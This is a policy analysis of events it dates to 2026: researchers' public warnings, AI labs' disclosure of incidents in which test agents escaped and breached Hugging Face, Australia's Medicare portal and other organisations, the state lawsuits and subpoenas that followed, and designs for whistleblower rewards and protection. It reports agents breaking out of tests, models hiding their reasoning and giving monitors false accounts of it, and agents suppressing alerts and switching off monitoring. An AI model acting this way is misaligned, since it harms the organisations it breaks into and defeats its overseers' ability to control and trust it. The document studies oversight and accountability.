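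### What researchers did in 2026

The best-known warnings of the year went to the public. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

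His colleagues had been saying the same in private. An Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon "took the group chat public", according to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. Other researchers then spoke publicly without leaving their jobs. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill everyone. Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments and encourages those who stay to consider how to use their leverage.

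Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded video interviews with current and former AI lab staff for a website, frominside.ai. It had published 12 of the 22 interviews, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The makers acknowledge that the sample isn't representative, because they approached people through their own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree. In a broader survey of AI researchers from December 2024, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 10%, though only about a tenth of the people approached replied.

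Others talked to reporters anonymously. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. Some feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost to itself, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

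### Why so many went public

More researchers may be using the official routes than is publicly known. The SEC and James's office keep informants' identities confidential, so the public is more likely to hear about researchers who post on X. The known cases therefore can't show that researchers prefer publicity, but they can show what kind of information researchers are willing to make public, and under whose name.

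Coxon, Hubinger and the people in the Palisade interviews mostly offered judgements about risk, and did not publish test results or describe how a particular model had failed. A general opinion reveals no trade secret, and a lab would find it awkward to punish someone for an opinion that its own chief executive has expressed. Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for companies to slow down.

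Specific information about models came from anonymous sources, such as Mills's informants, who described unreleased systems. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after The Information reported that the company had built recent models in a way that made their reasoning hard to monitor. The researchers denied being the source of the report (Landymore, 2026, *Sacked OpenAI Insiders Say the Company Is Firing Anyone Who Warns*). Whether or not they were, an OpenAI employee reading about the case would conclude that sharing details is much more dangerous than sharing opinions.

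Another explanation is that no enforcement agency could give the researchers what they wanted, because their main complaint was that companies were racing one another, which is legal. An SEC penalty would punish a company for lying to investors, years later, and leave the race unchanged. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that pressure from staff works because labs fear that their employees will come to see them as the villains, which would make recruiting harder. He also thinks events are moving too fast to wait for legislation. The timing of Amodei's essay fits this view, but doesn't prove that Coxon prompted the essay, because staff at several labs had been pressing for caution since the Hugging Face attack in July.

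Connor Leahy, who lobbies for AI regulation, gave a third reason in the same New York Times article, saying that researchers had long kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming alarmist. If he is right, the main barrier to stating an opinion was social, and Coxon lowered it without any change in the law. That would explain why several people spoke under their own names within days. But Mills's sources still wanted anonymity eleven weeks later, when voicing alarm had become respectable, and fear of losing their jobs or being sued over confidential information explains that better.

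A tester who has just watched a model take over a simulated network is in the hardest position, because what she saw is specific but broke no law. If she posts the result, her lab can dismiss her for disclosing confidential information. The SEC can do little for her without evidence of deception. Her best option in California is to tell a manager with the power to act, keep a record that she did, and take the result to the state's attorney general if nothing happens. SB 53 would then probably protect her, if the danger meets the law's definition of catastrophic.

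## How did AI labs disclose their incidents in 2026?

Outsiders prompted the two disclosures whose causes are clearest. In July, five days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May after a press report. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents that summer, and OpenAI later disclosed more. It is much harder to tell whether any lab disclosed an incident because it feared its own employees would.

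| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | When it told the victim or the state | When the public heard | What prompted the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 July for the attack on its own systems, 20 July for Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | The victim's discovery of the attack |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | June | Unclear | Unclear | September | Probably OpenAI's review of its agents' activity |
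| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Possibly a check of past tests after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 24 August | Meta's own finding, by its account |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | A press report |

### Hugging Face spoke before OpenAI

In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

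On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure*, which reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out an entire intrusion into its systems. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face did not know whose AI system it was. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

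OpenAI worked out its role in the attack over the next four days. Simon Willison, a software developer, summarises the company's account in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack, apparently without suspecting its own agents. On 19 July it discovered that agents from its cybersecurity tests had attacked its internal systems, and it began cancelling the credentials they had used. Some of the credentials it found belonged to Hugging Face, so on 20 July it asked the company to cancel those too. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public the next day.

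California gives a less flattering version in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that its Department of Justice filed in November. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. In a section heading of its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI instead says it "detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated".

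These accounts may be closer than they look. By its own timeline, OpenAI found the attack on its internal systems without help, but connected it to the attack on Hugging Face only after the two companies talked. It might have identified the victim on its own a few days later, since it already held the stolen credentials. It is also possible that Hugging Face's announcement prompted OpenAI to look. Either way, OpenAI said nothing until Hugging Face had gone to both the public and the police, so it could no longer choose whether the attack became known. It could still choose whether to admit responsibility, and it did so within a day of realising it was responsible.

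The independent review could not establish when OpenAI's staff first had reason to worry. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to analyse the attack only for the period from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period includes much of what the agents did, but not the earlier weeks, when California alleges that OpenAI missed the signs, or the week in which OpenAI decided what to tell people. The 91-page review therefore has a lot of detail about the agents but little about the managers.

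OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the researchers already held that view before July, some insiders knew about a weakness that outsiders could not see. But an employee who knew only about that weakness, and not about an agent's escape, would have had no crime to report.

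The attack also showed that OpenAI's tests had revealed little about its models' cyber capabilities. The year's clearest finding of a dangerous capability came instead from a victim's security team. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the attack "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*.

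### Incidents that no victim announced

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to notice an intruder. It detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI tools and ended it two days after detection, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Many organisations would not have noticed the attack, or would have mistaken the agents for ordinary hackers. If the victim does not notice an attack, only the lab can disclose it.

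OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to the California complaint. One of the sites was the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of this in September, when OpenAI was already reviewing its agents' past activity. In response to a later subpoena, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had notified the affected organisations and published its findings.

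The three months have two plausible explanations. OpenAI may not have known about the access until its review found it, which would mean its monitoring was at fault. Or it may have known earlier and waited, in which case a whistleblower could have revealed the matter sooner. Outsiders can't tell which is right without knowing when an employee first saw the evidence. OpenAI later disclosed further cases, including the six reports of odd behaviour in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

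Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). This came nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic may have searched its records because of what had happened at OpenAI, or it may already have been preparing its announcement. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in early September.

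Less is known about how Meta and Google disclosed their incidents. By 24 August Meta had disclosed that its system took unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Anthropic have both said they found the problems themselves. Google confirmed its May incident only after journalists reported it.

OpenAI's announcement probably made it easier for other labs to disclose their own incidents. By 30 July a lab could describe its incident as part of an industry-wide problem, whereas on 20 July it would have been the only lab known to have lost control of its agents in this way. A lab that kept quiet would also have looked worse if the press or a victim exposed it later. OpenAI itself now argues that the problem is shared. When California sued, Pusateri objected that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab".

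### Alabama's demand for information

State attorneys general moved first against OpenAI, mostly under consumer protection law. In August, Alabama's attorney general and 14 other Republican attorneys general wrote to the company, telling it to preserve its records of the attack and to stop the tests that led to it until it could run them safely. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who joined the letter, argued in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that innovation must not come at the expense of public safety.

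Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on 24 August as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). He asked for all potentially relevant documents, data and information. Scripps News reports that the subpoena covers safety protocols, records of the model's behaviour and the damage the attack caused.

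The subpoena reportedly also seeks the names of the staff who trained the model and of those who had raised concerns. Marshall's announcement mentions neither list, so the report deserves some caution. A company can earn leniency by identifying people under the Justice Department's naming rule, but it gets nothing for doing so under a subpoena. The list of staff who raised concerns would also identify people who had tried to prevent the harm.

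Such a list would help investigators find witnesses. A researcher who objected to a test in June could tell them what managers knew before the attack, which the METR and Redwood review did not cover. The researcher would be less happy about the list, because she would not have chosen to come forward. OpenAI's lawyers would compile it, so her employer would know that the state might call her as a witness. Some of her colleagues might then raise their doubts aloud to avoid leaving a record, while others might put them in writing, since a dated objection is good evidence that the writer was not to blame.

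OpenAI told CNN on the day of the subpoena that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would send a technical report to the relevant authorities. It published the report two days later. The subpoena is unlikely to have caused the review, since the company had already promised one.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

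OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made 27 of these cases public, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, which relays an NBC News report on the complaint. If both figures are right, the public knew of at most a third of the cases.

OpenAI counted the cases itself, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might mean that an agent opened a forbidden web page or that it broke into a company. Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set, so nobody outside the company can say how many were serious. The 27 cases OpenAI published could be the worst ones or the ones that outsiders were likely to discover.

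Still, the comparison is the best available evidence of how much a lab keeps to itself, because it compares one company's public disclosures with its own count. OpenAI chose when and how to describe the 27 cases publicly, but it gave the larger total to an office that had opened an investigation and could issue subpoenas. Bonta complains that even then the company sent little more than public material, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents.

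The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. Unfair competition in California covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. The nuisance claim rests on the theory that unsafe testing endangers everyone who uses a connected computer. Bonta wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation.

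The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every misled customer separately, which would make the total far larger. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order to change its practices probably matters more than a $400,000 penalty.

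Bonta built part of the case on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The lawsuit cites both, along with current and former employees who publicly warned of a catastrophic loss of control in the near future.

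A lab's lawyers could conclude from this that publishing less is legally safer, because it gives the state less to quote. California, unlike the Justice Department, had promised no leniency in return for disclosure. But Bonta also sued over what OpenAI held back, and the company's assurances of safety added as much to its legal exposure as its admissions did. If OpenAI had promised the public less about its safeguards, the deception claim would be weaker, however many incidents it had disclosed.

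OpenAI replied that its efforts since July had been extensive and transparent, that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. KPBS reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. That accusation recalls OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers around the start of October, which the company attributes to a breach of trust. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

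### Other inquiries

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also issued a subpoena. Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has a wider inquiry. An official confirmed on 30 September that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it.

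These are civil or political inquiries. Florida did open a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, but ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes it as a state case about the ChatGPT conversations of a man accused of a university shooting.

A criminal case over the July attack would most likely start from Hugging Face's report to law enforcement. Clement Delangue, its chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. If he is right, the hacking statute's intent requirement would be hard to meet. Federal prosecutors often keep an inquiry secret until they bring charges, and the Justice Department publishes a declination only after granting it, so a lab could be under investigation or negotiating for leniency without the public knowing.

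### Could OpenAI have earned a declination?

If prosecutors concluded that a manager at OpenAI had known that agents were inside another company's servers and had let them continue, OpenAI would have a possible crime to report, and the Corporate Enforcement Policy would apply.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July would not have counted as voluntary disclosure, because the company has to report to the Justice Department. A report to the department on the same day might not have counted either, because Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement at least five days earlier. If Hugging Face went to the FBI, the department already knew about the attack, though not who was behind it. OpenAI could argue that nobody in government knew about its manager's misconduct, which is a fair reading of the rule. But a source the company knew nothing about kept AAR's disclosure from counting as voluntary, and on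 that precedent OpenAI might well have fallen into Part II.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have reported any related crime in August and expected prosecutors to treat the disclosure as voluntary, provided that no one had complained to American authorities first. Reporting after the news came out in September would have been riskier, because prosecutors might already have read about it. A lab that suspects a crime therefore has a reason to tell prosecutors before it tells the public, even if only by a few hours.

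Most of the roughly 80 cases probably involve no crime, because nobody intended them. If one does, OpenAI's admission to California would put its chance of federal leniency at risk, and an incident report under SB 53 could do the same.

### What moved each lab

Labs published their accounts soonest when the victim spoke first. OpenAI published its account ten days after the Hugging Face attack began. The Medicare access took about three months to emerge, Google's incident took about four, and the earliest of Anthropic's three breaches may have taken more than three. This suggests that victims speed up disclosure, but five cases are a small sample. The Hugging Face attack was also the largest, which may be why Hugging Face noticed it, and a large attack is harder for a lab to overlook.

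Legal duty probably played a minor part in the first announcements. The Hugging Face attack did no physical harm, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the agents' behaviour met the law's test for deception, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. OpenAI may have filed a confidential report. Legal pressure had a more visible effect later, when Bonta's investigation produced the figure of more than 80.

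Government whistleblower awards are an even less likely cause, because an engineer who saw the logs in July could not have claimed one for reporting the hacking alone. The lawyers who advised OpenAI that week had more urgent worries, including the victim's report to law enforcement.

Leaks to the press are a more plausible source of pressure to disclose. Many engineers at OpenAI must have known about the attack by 20 July, and a company in that position has to assume that one of them might talk to a reporter. Google's confirmation shows that a press report can get a lab to acknowledge an incident after months of silence. The journalists' source may have been an employee, but could as easily have been someone at an affected organisation.

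Fear of insiders is difficult to detect because a lab that acts on it discloses the incident before an insider does. If an Anthropic manager argued in July that the company should disclose because its staff would not keep the secret, the only record would be in the company's own messages. The California case could make some of OpenAI's messages public. If it reaches the exchange of evidence, Bonta can ask for the emails in which OpenAI's executives discussed whether and when to tell Hugging Face, along with any earlier warnings from their staff.

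## Would payment, protection or freedom from blame bring dangerous findings out sooner?

A blame-free reporting office, like the one American pilots use, would probably bring out dangerous findings soonest when someone at a lab has made a mistake. Protection from dismissal matters more when a researcher has done nothing wrong but her managers want her to stay silent. Payment is the least promising option when a finding reveals no violation of the law, because there is no fine or forfeiture to fund an award and many lab staff own shares worth far more than a likely award.

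### Paying for the finding

The best evidence for payment comes from health care, where the government is a large customer and whistleblowers can often sue under the False Claims Act. Among the corporate frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, employees exposed 41% of the health care cases, compared with 14% in industries where whistleblowers could not bring such suits. The gap is wide, though health care may differ in other ways. For example, a billing clerk can check a false claim against a patient's chart.

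A March 2026 proposal would give AI whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction in the same way. It draws on past whistleblowing cases, and money played a part in 27% of them, although rewards were rarely available. National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026) describes a similar California privacy bill, AB 2021, introduced in February, under which an informant could receive 15% to 33% of the fines or settlement.

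On the same terms, the maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million would yield an award of at most $330,000, about a third of the $1 million that the tester with unvested shares expected to lose by speaking. Some of her colleagues have much more at stake. Nearly 600 Anthropic employees made more than $100 million each when the company listed, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). A 1% fall in the share price would cost each of them at least $1 million if they still held the shares.

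A share of a penalty is also worth nothing if no law was broken, so awards for reporting dangers that break no law would need another source of money. The Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP) draws on Treasury money under the Justice Department's general authority to pay rewards, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026), but it still requires criminal charges. Congress would probably have to authorise awards for findings that involve no crime. Another option is to charge the labs. A panel advising California's governor has recommended a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service, and the state could fund awards the same way.

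Labs already pay people to report some problems that break no law. OpenAI offers outside researchers up to $172,000, including bonuses, for reporting an exceptional security flaw, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) suggested extending such bounties to AI safety, either by holding open contests with a panel of judges or by inviting trusted testers to examine a lab's internal systems.

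A private bounty could let invited testers examine an unreleased model. But the lab would choose the testers and judge their findings, so the bounty would do little to expose a danger that managers wanted to hide. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) makes a similar objection to self-policing in general, citing OpenAI's dismissal of its safety researchers.

Money also rewards haste. Suppose a lab's danger threshold is two successes in ten attempts at a hacking task, and the model's true success rate is 10%, half the threshold. The model would still reach the threshold by luck in about a quarter of tests:

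1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

If the tester repeats the test and reports only when the model reaches the threshold both times, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 7%. An award for whoever reports first gives her a reason to skip the repeat.

Leaked detail is a greater worry. OpenAI pays more for a report with a reliable proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. This makes sense for software, because engineers can then fix the flaw. But proof that a model can help someone make a nerve agent may contain information that would help others make one.

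A fund could reduce both risks by paying only after a government examiner had rerun the test. The tester would send the test's name, score and date, and leave the transcripts at the lab. AB 2021 adds another check by requiring informants to have a lawyer to receive an award. These precautions would make payment safer but slower, and a researcher would still have to risk her job long before she knew whether she would be paid.

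### Protecting the person who speaks

Protection is less burdensome. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argues that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would burden companies very little because it would not require them to do anything before selling a model. The Act would also protect people who report some dangers that break no law.

Older protections have a poor record. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Richard Moberly, 2007) examines the first three years of whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won 3.6% of the initial decisions and 6.5% of the appeals to administrative judges. Some claims were presumably weak, and the figures leave out settlements. But many claims failed on technical grounds, for example because the law did not cover the worker or the type of report. Careful drafting could therefore matter as much as the remedies a law offers.

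AI law has gaps of this kind. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the federal bill could leave out evaluators contracted to test frontier models and employees who report breaches of state AI law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for the narrow range of staff that SB 53 covers.

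The penalty for punishing a whistleblower is also small. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts it at $10,000 per violation, about 1% of what the tester expects to lose. It adds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. A researcher might therefore report a danger and keep her job, but see nothing done about it.

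### What California and Anthropic propose

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released a panel's recommendations on 18 November 2026 that address several of these weaknesses. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, and widen the range of incidents that labs must report. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), labs would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown.

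The shutdown power would let an official act on a warning about a danger that breaks no law. The testing would let outsiders find a danger even if no employee spoke up. Newsom wants the legislature to pass a bill within 30 days of 23 November, before he leaves office, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has also promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

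Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had circulated its own federal bill. It would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Independent evaluators would review each lab regularly. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell Commerce about any imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

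This duty to report would do more to bring out dangerous findings than a right to speak would. An evaluator who must report does not have to choose between silence and her career, and the duty applies even if the lab has broken no law. But the lab could still pay the evaluators, as long as their fee did not depend on the result. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with labs so that they will keep getting work. California's panel suggests that officials might assign auditors instead.

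Safety advocates attacked the rest of Anthropic's draft. Under it, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt one at all. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

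The draft could also accidentally weaken protection in California. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. If federal law cancelled the state's reporting duties, the employees whom SB 53 protects would have fewer breaches to report.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

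The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

A pilot who breaks a rule can report the violation to NASA. NASA's analysts remove details that could identify her and return the part of the form with her name on it, stamped with the date. They issue alerts about urgent hazards and add the report to a public database. Under its own rules, the FAA cannot use the report against her. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if she can show that she reported to NASA within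 ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly. The FAA must also not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names still attached.

We can tell from the number of reports that pilots trust the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory for its air traffic controllers, but promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment for honest mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the scheme to about 980 in its first year. Compulsory reporting must account for some of that increase, so Denmark's experience supports combining a duty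 to report with a promise not to punish.

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab leaves a gap in the network rules around a hacking test, and an agent gets out through it. She notices before anyone else. Under a similar system, she could tell a neutral office the same day, and the office could warn other labs to check for the same gap. An early warning about one of the 2026 escapes might have prompted other labs to check their tests, if someone had noticed the escape.

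The Justice Department's naming rule gives engineers a reason not to report their mistakes. If a lab suspects a crime and wants leniency, it may give prosecutors an engineer's written account of her own mistake. An AI version of the pilots' system would therefore need a law keeping her report out of prosecutors' hands. Like the privilege in *Upjohn*, this law would protect her account but not the underlying facts, so prosecutors could still use the lab's logs.

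It would also have to limit the lab's power to discipline employees who report. The FAA's waiver doesn't stop an airline from disciplining a pilot, so airlines handle this through separate agreements with the FAA and, usually, the pilots' unions. AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so the threat of dismissal matters more to them.

Critics of immunity object that it shelters the reckless. In 1982, a federal appeals court refused the waiver in the pilots' system to a Western Airlines captain who had landed his Boeing 737 at Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of Sheridan. It ruled that his conduct had been reckless. The judges compared a person who turns suddenly and spills coffee with one who sets the cup on the edge of a table. The second does not intend a spill, but he chooses to take the risk, so the spill is not inadvertent.

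The same standard would separate the engineer who mistyped a network rule from a manager who ran the test with monitoring off to save time. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as an engineer who skipped a check because her manager had set an impossible deadline. But the immunity would not cover executives who read a warning and decided to ignore it.

### Which conflicts can be designed away

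The table compares the three designs, assuming that the finding itself breaks no law.

| | Speed | Accuracy | Care with hazardous information | Accountability for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Quick tips, slow payment | Weak unless someone reruns the test | Weak if detail earns more | Low, unless leaders broke a law |
| Protection | Uncertain, because the worker still takes a risk | Good, since exaggeration earns nothing | Good with a secure recipient | Depends on the recipient's powers |
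| Freedom from blame | Fast for honest mistakes | Good on causes, since the person responsible explains them | Good with a secure recipient | Low, unless the rules exclude recklessness |

Payment and freedom from blame conflict directly. If a colleague could earn an award by reporting the engineer's mistake on Monday, the engineer could not safely spend until Tuesday working out what went wrong. Colleagues would also become less willing to discuss errors with one another. A legislature could limit the damage by paying only for evidence that a lab had concealed a finding it was obliged to report. The penalty for that violation could then fund the award.

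Such a duty revives Arlen's problem, because a lab that must report what it finds has a reason to run fewer tests. Independent testing, which California's panel and Anthropic's draft both include, would solve much of this problem, but it would not help with risks that only the lab's own researchers know to look for.

The conflict between learning from a report and punishing its author is easier to solve, because the two jobs can go to different offices. California has not separated them for employees. SB 53 protects staff who report a danger to the attorney general, the official who sued OpenAI in November. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't sue labs, and it also has to accept incident reports from the public, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. But the statute doesn't list it among the recipients to whom employees can report with protection. The state could add it to the list and bar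 the attorney general from using an employee's report against that employee.

Either office would need staff who can understand and verify a report that a model could help make a biological weapon. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* makes this point about the attorney general's office, which has announced it is hiring an AI expert.

A secure office would also reduce the conflict between speed and accuracy. A tester could report her first result at once, mark it as unconfirmed and send the repeat result a few days later, because nobody outside would have acted on the first one. California's proposed 48-hour deadline will work better if a lab can correct its report without penalty.

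SB 53 already exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, which protects the employees and keeps hazardous detail out of circulation but also prevents voters from judging whether officials acted. After unnamed lab staff warned in November about unreleased models, Representative Greg Casar wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. An office could publish the kind of danger, the date of the report and what the lab did about it, while withholding the method. For some biological findings, even the kind of danger may be too much to publish.

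Keeping reports anonymous is also harder at an AI lab than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have flown a given approach, but perhaps six people have tested a particular unreleased model, and their manager would know who wrote the report. Confidentiality therefore can't replace protection from dismissal for these testers.

Executives are easier to hold accountable once they have received a warning. If the office recorded when it passed a finding to the chief executive, the lab could not later claim ignorance. Suppose the engineer reports the gap on 1 June, the office warns the chief executive on 3 June, and another agent escapes through the same gap on 20 June. The engineer's error would still count as a mistake, but the chief executive would have knowingly left the gap open for 17 days.
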